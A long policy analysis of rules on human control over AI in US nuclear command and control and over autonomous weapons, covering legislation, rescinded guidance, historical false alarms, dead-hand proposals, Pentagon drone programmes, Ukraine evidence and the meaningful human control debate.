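The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 report as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy, and in substance it probably is, but the wording differs in two ways. The new phrase "in all cases" appears to rule out exceptions, such as an emergency in which the president is dead or out of reach. The new text also omits "all actions critical to". The 2022 wording required a human at each critical step. Under the new wording, an official could argue that one person somewhere in the warning process is enough, or even that the president is that person. The older wording was harder to evade, though there is no sign that officials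 intended to loosen the requirement.

Even the older wording was unclear, because the review did not define which actions are "critical". A satellite operator informs the president's decision, and so does an analyst who wrote about Russian intentions a month earlier. The Pentagon's definition of "human in the loop" does not resolve this, because it was written for weapons whose operators select targets, and a warning officer does not select any. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions among the nuclear powers and no active talks on how to apply the principle. An officer who has 30 seconds to forward a software assessment might count as in the loop, even if people in that position tend to defer to the machine.

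Because of that gap, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found no dedicated framework for governing AI in nuclear systems and noted that existing initiatives mostly concentrate on human control of the decision.

### Which texts bind anyone

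A posture review guides the Pentagon only as long as the administration in office wants it to. The NPT has no rule about AI, so a president could abandon the position the United States stated at the treaty's conference without breaking the treaty. The Biden–Xi statement has no definitions or means of checking compliance, but it was something of an achievement because China had not made such a joint commitment with the United States before. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior White House official for arms control, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people in the nuclear field had wondered why they needed to discuss AI at all when they had so many practical problems.

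Section 1638 will outlast any president unless Congress repeals it. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the first US law on AI in nuclear command, and says it ensures that final authorisation stays firmly under human control. The second claim goes too far, because the section declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards but does not forbid any system, withhold any money or require any report. Its official title begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion. The first half of the section recommends using AI to protect communications and early-warning networks, improve planning and model how ageing warheads would work. A Senate committee has since proposed a statutory ban.

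### The prohibition that ended in June 2026

The 2024 White House framework was the only text that explicitly set out what agencies must not do. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose of removing a human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decision. This rule was broader than the ban that PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* described, which covered any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. It would have been illegal for the Pentagon to deliberately adopt the first imaginary system, in which software replaces the warning officers.

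The framework also let an agency's chief AI officer waive minimum risk practices, such as testing and operator training, for "high-impact" uses. These waivers could last up to a year at a time and did not cover prohibited uses. The words "intent or purpose" were a weakness in the rule, because an agency that kept its warning officers but gave them less and less to do might never have intended to remove anyone.

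The list also barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly telling readers so. This could have mattered almost as much in a crisis, because a president looking at a summary of Russian troop movements would at least have known whether any analyst had worked on it.

In NSPM-11, President Trump rescinded the October 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework existed to fulfil a section of that memorandum, so it was very likely rescinded too. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

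The White House ordered two documents that could restore the prohibition, both due in early September 2026. One is a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The president wanted it to match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate, but those rules don't cover nuclear launch, because civilian agencies have no role in it. The other is a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", which is the more natural place for a nuclear rule. A ban in the annex would bind the Pentagon as firmly as the old one did, but the public could not read it, and neither could the foreign governments that the United States is urging to make the same promise.

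Other protections remain. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, and its definition of that chain as a succession of "individuals" means software cannot hold command authority. The Pentagon's long-standing nuclear safety standards require positive measures against any launch that a competent authority has not ordered. Section 1638 is still law, and the report to the NPT conference came out only weeks before the memorandum. The repeal therefore looks more like a side effect of removing the previous administration's AI rules than a decision to let machines launch nuclear weapons.

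Most of the surviving protections, however, apply to carrying out the president's decision. The prohibition was the only published order to agencies that also required people in the steps that inform the president, and the military most wants to use AI in those steps.

### What Strategic Command wants from AI

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI and data analysis would give the United States a "decision advantage" and let it better integrate conventional and nuclear forces. He also asked for "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025).

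Correll, his successor, has been more specific. In his 2025 answers to the Senate, he said he wanted to add data from "non-traditional" sensors to make the warning system more accurate, though he did not say there that AI would do the work. In 2026 he told an intelligence conference that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control could gain an "existential" advantage. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he expects AI to flag signs of change long before an analyst would notice them, and to model missions quickly in support of leaders' objectives. He also said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions. That assurance is narrower than the 2022 policy, which also covers actions critical to informing a decision, such as judging a radar track, that may not be "key decisions" themselves. At Strategic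 Command's annual symposium in August 2026, he listed integrating AI alongside modernising NC3 and the nuclear forces, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

Work on some warning software is under way. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced plans in September 2026 for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and point out connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by judging from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Agahi adds that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or spot odd readings from a failing sensor.

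Analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Their example of continuing nuclear work was cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

A change in nuclear strategy may increase the demand for planning software. Liang (2026) reported in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that a review of US nuclear forces would recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes. The policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said it was not a broad rewrite of strategy like the one in 2022, according to Newsbomb's *Washington Times*, a Greek account of an American newspaper's report. A president with more options and the same few minutes to choose will depend more on the people or software that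 narrow the list. If a program discards 40 options and shows the president three, it has informed the decision in a way the president can't see from those three.

The risks vary widely between these uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, offers tests for identifying lower-risk applications: they have small stakes, leave time for human review, allow clear evaluation and can be isolated if they fail. Aircraft maintenance does well on all of these tests, while attack warning fails at least the first two. The article also argues that AI could strengthen human control in suitable uses, such as controlling access to weapons.

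The best argument for using AI in early warning is that it might give the president more time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* makes this argument on the grounds that software can process large volumes of sensor data faster than people can. Saving three minutes of analysis would improve safety if commanders gave all three to the president. Software that told operators when a sensor had failed would also improve safety, and neither benefit requires removing the operators.

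### The case for an absolute rule

In ordinary uses, people come to trust AI by correcting its mistakes. They cannot correct a mistaken nuclear launch, which could kill millions of people and set off a retaliation that kills many millions more.

A second difficulty is that there has never been a missile attack with nuclear warheads, so engineers cannot train or test software on data from a real one. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, an analysis for the John Quincy Adams Society, points out that developers have to rely on simulations and substitutes, whose assumptions may be wrong. She warns that a "brittle" system would fail in conditions outside its training, such as strange radar reflections from the atmosphere, and that an "overfitted" one, which has learned its examples too closely, might mistake a routine military exercise for the start of a war.

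More capable AI reduces these problems without removing them, because nobody can measure how well a system recognises an event that has never happened. Engineers can measure false alarms, but when real attacks are very rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a program reviews 1,000 rocket launches and other heat signals a year and wrongly declares an attack once in every 10,000 signals. It will give one false alarm every ten years on average. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and that the program would never miss one. Over 1,000 years it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true alarm, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 1%.

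If a second sensor's errors are independent of the first's, both would be wrong about the same signal only once in 100 million cases, or once in 100,000 years at this rate. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 99%. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why warning officers insist on using satellites and radars together. Fusing the data could weaken this safeguard, because a flaw in a single program that processes both streams can corrupt both at once. The two confirmations an officer sees may then come from the same error.

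### The false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected any missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

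In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. Displays showed two missiles coming from submarines, then a couple of hundred, and the totals kept changing erratically. Bomber crews started their engines. As before, the sensors had detected nothing, and officers discovered this by checking the displays against the sensors.

In both cases the sensors worked, but the equipment that combined or displayed their reports failed. Officers caught the errors because they had access to the raw reports and knew how to read them. Operators could not make the same check if an AI system gave them only a finished assessment.

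The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 had a different cause. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds led satellites to report five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a surprise attack to involve far more than five missiles. The political scientist Nathan Orlando retells this story in the journal *Survival*, and RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language news report, summarises his article. Orlando believes that if Petrov had followed procedure, Soviet leaders would almost certainly have ordered a launch. That seems too confident, because their ground radars would have shown no missiles a few minutes later. But relations between Moscow and Washington were terrible that autumn, so the false alarm was still dangerous.

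Orlando also describes an alarm from 5 October 1960, when a radar in Greenland detected the moon rising over Norway and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. According to the usual account, a senior NORAD officer asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York. Only someone thinking about Soviet politics, and not just the radar report, would have asked that.

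The case for keeping people in launch decisions is that the next error will probably come from a source nobody has thought of. Modern software would recognise the moon and might well recognise sunlight on clouds, since engineers now know to include both in its training. It might even have a good model of what a surprise attack would look like. People and software tend to fail in different ways, which is an argument for using both, with the software able to flag possible errors but not to order a launch.

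These stories are limited as evidence because, if someone had launched in response to a false alarm, there might be no one left to report it. Four good outcomes cannot show how often a frightened, tired officer would make the wrong decision. But they do show that automatic warnings of attack have repeatedly been false, and that a system designed to fire on such warnings would have had several opportunities to launch by mistake.

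### The proposal for an automated American response

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need an AI system to order a nuclear response. Hypersonic missiles manoeuvre on their way to a target, and stealthy cruise missiles are hard to see on radar. Both can shorten the warning of an attack, and Lowther and McGiffin worried that this might leave too little time to find the president, brief them and get a decision. An enemy who believed a sudden strike would kill the president before any order went out might be tempted to try it. Lowther and McGiffin therefore proposed a system that would detect an attack, choose among responses that people had decided in advance, and direct the forces.

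Such a system is called a "dead hand", after the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which Russia is believed to retain. Orlando opposes the idea but acknowledges that its main attraction is certainty, since retaliation would go ahead even if part of the command system stopped working. He also notes estimates that new weapons could cut the time for a decision to three minutes.

Lowther and McGiffin identified a real problem, but automation is a poor solution. The time pressure comes mostly from the wish to fire land-based missiles before they are hit. The United States also has submarines at sea that an enemy cannot reliably find, and they can retaliate hours or days later. Correll wrote in 2025 that the combination of land, sea and air forces ensures that no adversary believes it could eliminate the American ability to respond. If he is right, an enemy gains little by striking quickly, and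 a president can wait until the warheads land or the warning proves false.

A stronger argument for automated launch is that submarines are no use if everyone who could lawfully order them to fire is dead or cut off. The United States already prepares for this with a line of presidential succession, command aircraft and several independent communication links. These may not be good enough, and they are ageing. But better aircraft, more links and successors who are kept well apart would fix the weakness, and they would not start a war over a false alarm, as an automated system might.

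Perimeter is a weaker precedent than it first appears. Guerra calls it semi-autonomous, and most accounts describe a small crew in a bunker who could launch only if leaders had activated the system beforehand, sensors had registered nuclear explosions and contact with the high command had been lost. Waiting for explosions is much safer than acting on a warning. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to solve the problem of short warning, so their system would have had to act faster, relying on the same kind of signals that were wrong in 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983.

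An automated launch system could deter enemies only if they knew it existed and believed it worked, so the United States would have to disclose it and convince them. Disclosure would invite foreign intelligence services to study how to disable it, and a terrorist group or a third country might try to trigger it. If a war began by mistake, the other side could not explain itself to a machine following a plan, or negotiate a stop with it. Since 2022, US policy has required people in decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

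A defender of the idea could reply that a human would still be in the loop, because a president would have switched the system on. That reasoning is close to official US policy on conventional weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with most of the nuclear texts. Both the 2022 review and the 2026 report require a human to be involved in executing the decision, and section 1638 refers to "positive human actions" at that stage. The Biden–Xi statement is more open to this reading because it mentions only the decision.

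A ChinaTalk discussion with Vaddi and Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms, concluded that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but that Russia does. Russia relies more on land-based missiles and has long feared a strike on its leadership, which probably explains the difference. The discussion also raised the possibility that future AI could let an enemy find submarines, which would weaken the American case for waiting. The Federation of American Scientists has a similar concern about AI that tracks nuclear forces. If the submarines became vulnerable, the pressure to decide within minutes would grow, and so would support for proposals like Lowther and McGiffin's. But false alarms would still be a problem, so it would be better to find new ways to hide or protect the forces.

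## The case for fielding autonomous weapons faster

People who want autonomous conventional weapons sooner worry, as nuclear planners do, that human decisions take time. Although a hasty launch is the greater danger in a nuclear crisis, they argue that in a conventional battle an operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot may lose the ship they are defending. They add that an enemy can jam the operator's radio link, that the United States needs huge numbers of cheap weapons to match China, and that rivals will field autonomous weapons whatever Washington does.

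### The official argument

The Department of War (2026) made the bluntest official case for speed in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told commanders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as its users intend. He also told officials to remove obstacles in testing, certification, contracting and hiring, and ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

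Hegseth also started seven projects, each with a single leader and six months to show a first result. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, including "kill chain execution".

The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09. Senior review is a Pentagon rule, not a statute, so the board could arguably waive it, although the directive reserves that power for the deputy secretary. Hegseth gave no evidence for his ranking of the two risks. The right ranking surely depends on the system, because people can correct a model's badly drafted supply orders but cannot undo a munition's strike on a bus it misidentified as a troop carrier.

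President Trump added the argument about rivals in NSPM-11, writing that competitors had kept deploying autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He also argued that AI can make strikes more precise and so spare civilians. But the memorandum requires agencies to test AI systems rigorously, and it makes assurance one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Trump therefore treats testing as a condition of going faster, whereas Hegseth had listed it among the things that slow the Pentagon down.

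The joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April goes further on autonomy. Doctrine is official guidance on how to fight and does not buy or approve any weapon. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions, and foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Under the directive, a system that initiated attacks this way would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The doctrine also says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

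"May require" is a hedged forecast. The drafters warned against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. They also wrote that AI raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but they did not supply any.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. But he said people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported.

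### Jamming, saturation and mass

Most small attack drones send video to a pilot by radio and receive steering commands in return. A jammer drowns those commands in noise. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, which favours a jammer near the target. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer is 20 times closer, so at equal power its signal arrives 400 times stronger. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last stretch of the flight, when the pilot has to steer most precisely, whereas software aboard the drone could steer without the link.

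Saturation attacks can overwhelm human operators. Suppose 100 drones approach a base at 50 metres a second and the radar picks them up 5 kilometres out. The defenders have 100 seconds. An operator who takes ten seconds to check each drone and approve a shot can deal with ten of them, so the base needs ten operators, each with a weapon ready to fire. A warship has even less time against a supersonic sea-skimming missile, which may come over the horizon 25 kilometres away and hit about 30 seconds later.

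The argument from mass is mainly about China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, called mass China's biggest advantage, because it has more ships, missiles and people. Cheap drones might offset some of that advantage. Their low price also matters for what planners call the cost exchange, which favours an attacker whose weapon costs less than the one needed to stop it. LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, costs between $20,000 and $50,000, according to the Russian news report *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил* (Newsinfo.ru, 2026). A Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, which would buy 80 to 200 LUCAS drones.

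The war with Iran made this argument more urgent. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* said that the year's operations had shown how thin American munitions stocks are. It also criticised the Pentagon for being slow to buy innovative technology and to apply the lessons of recent battlefields to training and doctrine.

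Drones need autonomy only when they outnumber pilots. If each drone needs its own pilot, flying 1,000 at once takes 1,000 trained people and 1,000 working links. If software lets one person direct 20 drones, 50 people are enough.

### What is being built

Most of the new systems fly or steer themselves. Far fewer, on the public evidence, choose what to attack.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that carry missiles or sensors, and the Air Force wants to fly them alongside crewed fighters. Newsinfo.ru reports that the Air Force plans at least 500 by 2032 and about 1,000 later. The two models are General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. Six companies are writing the software that flies them. Anduril's aircraft made its first flight in October 2025 without a pilot steering it from the ground.

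Air Force officials have said that a person will authorise any use of lethal force by these aircraft. By that description, they are autonomous aircraft carrying semi-autonomous weapons. The software can position the drone, keep it a safe distance from the lead aircraft and propose a shot, while a pilot in a nearby fighter chooses the target. But the Air Force buys the software separately from the airframe, so it could later install a version that selects targets. That version would need senior review under the current directive.

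LUCAS is a one-way attack drone that US forces first used in combat against Iran. A drone of this type can fly for hours without a pilot, but like a cruise missile, it normally heads for coordinates that somebody entered before launch, so its targeting is not autonomous. It would become an autonomous weapon if it had a camera and a list of vehicles to look for.

Drone boats vary more in how they use autonomy. In June 2026, a Navy drone boat picked up the crew of a helicopter that had come down at sea, apparently the first rescue of its kind, according to the military news outlet Defense One. The rescue required navigation but no targeting. A remote crew may still choose an armed boat's targets, though Project Whiplash's jet skis might eventually do without one.

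The case for letting weapons choose their own targets is strongest for counter-drone defences, because the targets have nobody aboard and the defenders have only seconds to respond. The directive also exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review. The Senate's spending bill includes extra money for the Coyote, a small interceptor with one version that destroys drones and another that disables them by non-kinetic means, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The main danger is that the software might fire on a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft, which is a reason to keep an operator who can stop it.

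### From Replicator to a four-star command

Hicks made her remark about China when introducing Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. By then the Pentagon had received hundreds, according to press reports. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in the numbers the Pentagon wanted. Officials also struggled to find software that could coordinate large groups of drones from different makers.

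Replicator is the closest thing to a trial of fast fielding, and problems with production, price and software performance held it back. Senior review was not among the listed problems, and more permissive rules on target selection would not have fixed any of them.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over from Replicator. Jules Hurst, the official performing the duties of Pentagon comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that finds the best technology and works on integrating it (Edwards, 2026, *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*).

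Around the start of July 2026, Hegseth put the group under a single manager, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. This portfolio manager for unmanned systems oversees the development, purchase, fielding and upkeep of drones across the department. The manager's office also took over the Defense Innovation Unit and the joint task force for countering drones, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Collaborative Combat Aircraft and other large aircraft stayed with the military services.

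The manager reports to the deputy secretary, Steven Feinberg, who can also waive senior review, the most demanding check on an autonomous weapon. Feinberg is therefore responsible both for getting drones to the troops quickly and for deciding whether a weapon can skip that review. This may be efficient, but an official with no stake in the delivery schedule would scrutinize waivers more carefully.

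On 30 September Hegseth announced the largest change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general or admiral, with powers similar to those of a military service. A one-year effort, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. The project's leaders, Owen West of the Defense Innovation Unit and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and intend to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. According to Vincent, they define its mission as building affordable unmanned systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange". The wording Vincent quotes does not cover how much autonomy a weapon may have.

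Hegseth said that new systems would be tested in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat to determine which ones to expand. Using a weapon in combat counts as fielding it under the directive, so a weapon that needs senior review could not have its first trial in combat without that approval or a waiver. Combat trials are much less of a problem for reconnaissance drones, or for semi-autonomous drones that have finished their ordinary testing.

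For Project Meridian, a related study of future warfare, Hegseth asked three outsiders to identify gaps in American capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. One of the three is Palmer Luckey, whose company, Anduril, would be an obvious candidate to fill those gaps.

In June, some senators proposed a similar idea in the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill, which would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. A committee staff member said Ukraine's separate drone service partly inspired it, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) suggests that senators see the arrangement as temporary and expect the services to eventually take back the job of preparing drone forces.

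Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command needs authorisation in law, but the House version of the bill does not provide it. By early December, support for the command in the bill looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. West and Strasiser write that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers without new legislation, which might produce a smaller organisation with the same name.

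Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, doubts that one structure suits every drone. He points out that the word "drone" covers both a $500 quadcopter and a $150 million Triton surveillance aircraft, and he expects friction because the services use drones for different jobs.

### The money

The administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. More than $74 billion of that was for drones and counter-drone systems, triple the year before. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's share was nearly $55 billion.

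Almost all of the group's money depended on a bill that now looks unlikely to pass. The White House put $350 billion of the defence request into budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. That part included $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk. That left only about $1 billion of the group's request in the regular budget. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up money for the new command was to come from the same bill.

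In July the House voted 216 to 214 for a budget resolution that allowed for $60 billion of new defence spending instead of $350 billion. The Senate had adopted none by mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 12 November Trump urged senators to pass the full amount before Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the biggest obstacles had come from his own party, according to Mesa (2026) in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*. A week later Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, reported that many Republicans did not want to spend their last days in power adding to the national debt. On 5 December the budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the bill was probably a dead end and said the White House would look for "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation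 No Longer A Path*.

The regular spending bills would provide much less. The House Appropriations Committee would give the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $1 billion and the counter-drone task force $1.4 billion. Republicans on the Senate committee would add $3 billion for the group, less than a tenth of what the administration wanted for it, and $2 billion for the task force.

The senators objected to the method of payment. They argued that companies build factories when they expect orders every year, and that a single large payment doesn't lead them to expect that. They also complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The Pentagon later reported that it had committed 97.5% of the money by the end of September 2026. If both figures are right, it committed nearly half of a $152 billion fund in about three months.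 That weakens the complaint about slow spending, but it raises doubts about how carefully officials chose what to fund.

The Pentagon is operating until 11 December under a stopgap funding law that generally bars it from starting new programmes or raising production rates. These limits slow the fielding of autonomous weapons more than any rule on autonomy does. Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, expects Congress to extend the stopgap into March with exemptions for urgent needs, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*.

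The sums are also a poor measure of spending on autonomous weapons, because a budget line for drones includes remotely piloted aircraft, unarmed scouts and munitions that fly to fixed coordinates. The published figures don't show how much would pay for software that selects targets.

### What onboard targeting adds in Ukraine

The best evidence on jamming comes from Ukraine, where both sides use enormous numbers of drones and jam them heavily. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. These are small drones that a pilot steers through a video feed. The failure rate varied with the pilot's skill and the part of the front, and jamming was only one cause of the failures.

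In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS put the success rate of manually piloted drones at 10 to 20%, and that of drones that could steer themselves to the target at 70 to 80%. A task that had taken eight or nine drones might therefore take one or two. Those drone counts are roughly consistent with the success rates, since a unit needs nearly seven drones per hit on average at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

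Even if the true gain were half the fivefold figure, it would be worth having. But the figure does not come from a controlled comparison, in which similar pilots attack similar targets under similar jamming. Units may save their better drones for easier shots, and developers have an interest in quoting their best results. Jammers and camouflage also improve, so a rate from 2025 may no longer hold.

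The estimates also concern a narrow kind of autonomy. In a typical system, the pilot finds a vehicle on the video feed and locks the software onto it, and the drone follows that image for the last few hundred metres, where the jamming is worst. The weapon is therefore semi-autonomous, like the drones in Operation Spiderweb. The estimates are evidence for onboard guidance, but they don't measure what a drone would gain by choosing its own target.

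Both armies also counter jamming without AI by using drones that unspool a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. But it adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so these drones have not replaced radio-controlled ones.

There is much less evidence about autonomous target selection. The conflicting reports on Russia's V2U give no hit rates. Hegseth did not claim that Ukraine had shown the value of target selection either. He said in September that the lesson is "not that one type of drone wins wars", but that a military needs a system built to adapt. Ukrainian units get new software and radio frequencies from engineers close to the front, and a faster American process could copy that without changing the operator's role.

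### How much of this requires a machine to choose

Each military argument supports some autonomy, but mostly in less contentious forms than weapons that select their own targets. If jamming is worst near the target, the operator can choose the target before the drone gets there. Saturation attacks justify letting a machine fire, but the weapons used against them are defensive, and the US has permitted such weapons for decades. More money for interceptors would help a ship under attack more than a new rule would.

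Using drones in large numbers requires fewer pilots per drone, but it doesn't always require people to make fewer decisions about targets. One planner can give 200 drones the coordinates of 200 parked aircraft the evening before an attack, and the drones then navigate, coordinate their arrival and avoid defences on their own. The planner needs 200 checked targets, so intelligence becomes the bottleneck. One person may not be able to check that many carefully, a concern that applies to every decision-support system.

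The argument that the US must keep up with its rivals is the least specific. If Russia fields drones that choose their own targets, jamming their radio links will not stop them, and American forces will need more ways to shoot them down. That doesn't mean American attack drones must choose their own targets too. Matching Russia would make sense if autonomous target selection won battles, but the public evidence from Ukraine doesn't settle whether it does.

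This reply is weakest for moving targets at long range. Suppose China is invading Taiwan and has cut most American satellite links. If a drone needs two hours to reach the Taiwan Strait, a ship sailing at 20 knots can move up to 74 kilometres after an operator picks it as a target. Without an update on the ship's position, the drone must either search for ships or turn back. A missile could cover the same distance in 25 minutes, during which the ship would move about 15 kilometres, so the missile's seeker would have a much smaller area to search. But such missiles are expensive and scarce. In this case, relying on large numbers of cheap drones does push towards autonomous targeting, because those drones are slow.

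A warship is easier to recognise than a truck under trees, and a commander could limit the drones' search to a small area of sea and a few hours. But the Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping lane, and China has practised moving troops on civilian ferries. A ferry full of soldiers is a lawful target and may look exactly like one full of passengers. A commander could restrict the drones to ships with the shape and radar emissions of a warship, and accept that some troop ferries would get through.

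The directive already lets senior officials review and approve such a weapon. Advocates of faster fielding would have a stronger case for loosening that review if they could point to a useful weapon it had delayed, but so far nobody has publicly identified one.

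## The case for meaningful human control and an international treaty

Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials could approve a drone that searches the Taiwan Strait for warships, and no other government would have a say. About 100 governments, the Red Cross and a coalition of campaign groups want binding international rules for such weapons. Many of them also want to replace the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" with meaningful human control, under which people keep control over attacks as well as the decision to launch.

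### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty clause that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. At the time, ministers were assuring Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an uncrewed aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and it thought this would be legal if the system applied the rules of war properly. Both statements can be true if "human control" only means that somebody set the mission's parameters, which is the case for every mission. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude that reading.

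The group listed three minimum requirements. The operator and planners need enough information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the likely immediate and long-term effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

These requirements apply to each attack. One attack can include several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a new judgement about the target and its surroundings. An operator who sends a drone to search a rectangle for tanks lacks meaningful control, because the drone may then make five attacks in five places after that single decision. An operator who marks a tank on a screen and sends the drone to it has meaningful control if they know enough about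 the tank.

Article 36 (2015) argued that control must mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt. American diplomats used almost the same example in 2018 to argue against the term "human control". Both sides therefore agree that reflexive approval is inadequate, and part of their dispute is about wording. They also disagree about timing, because the United States thinks judgment during design and planning can be enough, while Article 36 wants a person to think about each attack.

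The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets out two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would call off a strike because a school bus had stopped beside the target, the system must call it off too. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

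Neither condition requires a person to operate the weapon directly. A weapon that chose its own targets could in principle meet both, but a hand-flown drone could fail the second if nobody understood its aiming software. The philosophers are therefore closer to the American view than most campaigners are. But tracking is very hard to achieve in practice, because a weapon has to respond correctly to situations the commander never thought about.

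### Can a machine judge proportionality?

The legal argument starts from the rule against attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians. The group Article 36 points out that nobody can say exactly how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, so applying the rule takes a moral judgment. British officials had treated this as a technical problem, and in 2011 they expected AI to be able to solve it in less than 15 years. AI has improved greatly since then, but the group's objection doesn't depend on how good the software is. If two experienced lawyers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether three civilian deaths are excessive for one command post, engineers have no agreed answers to train a system on.

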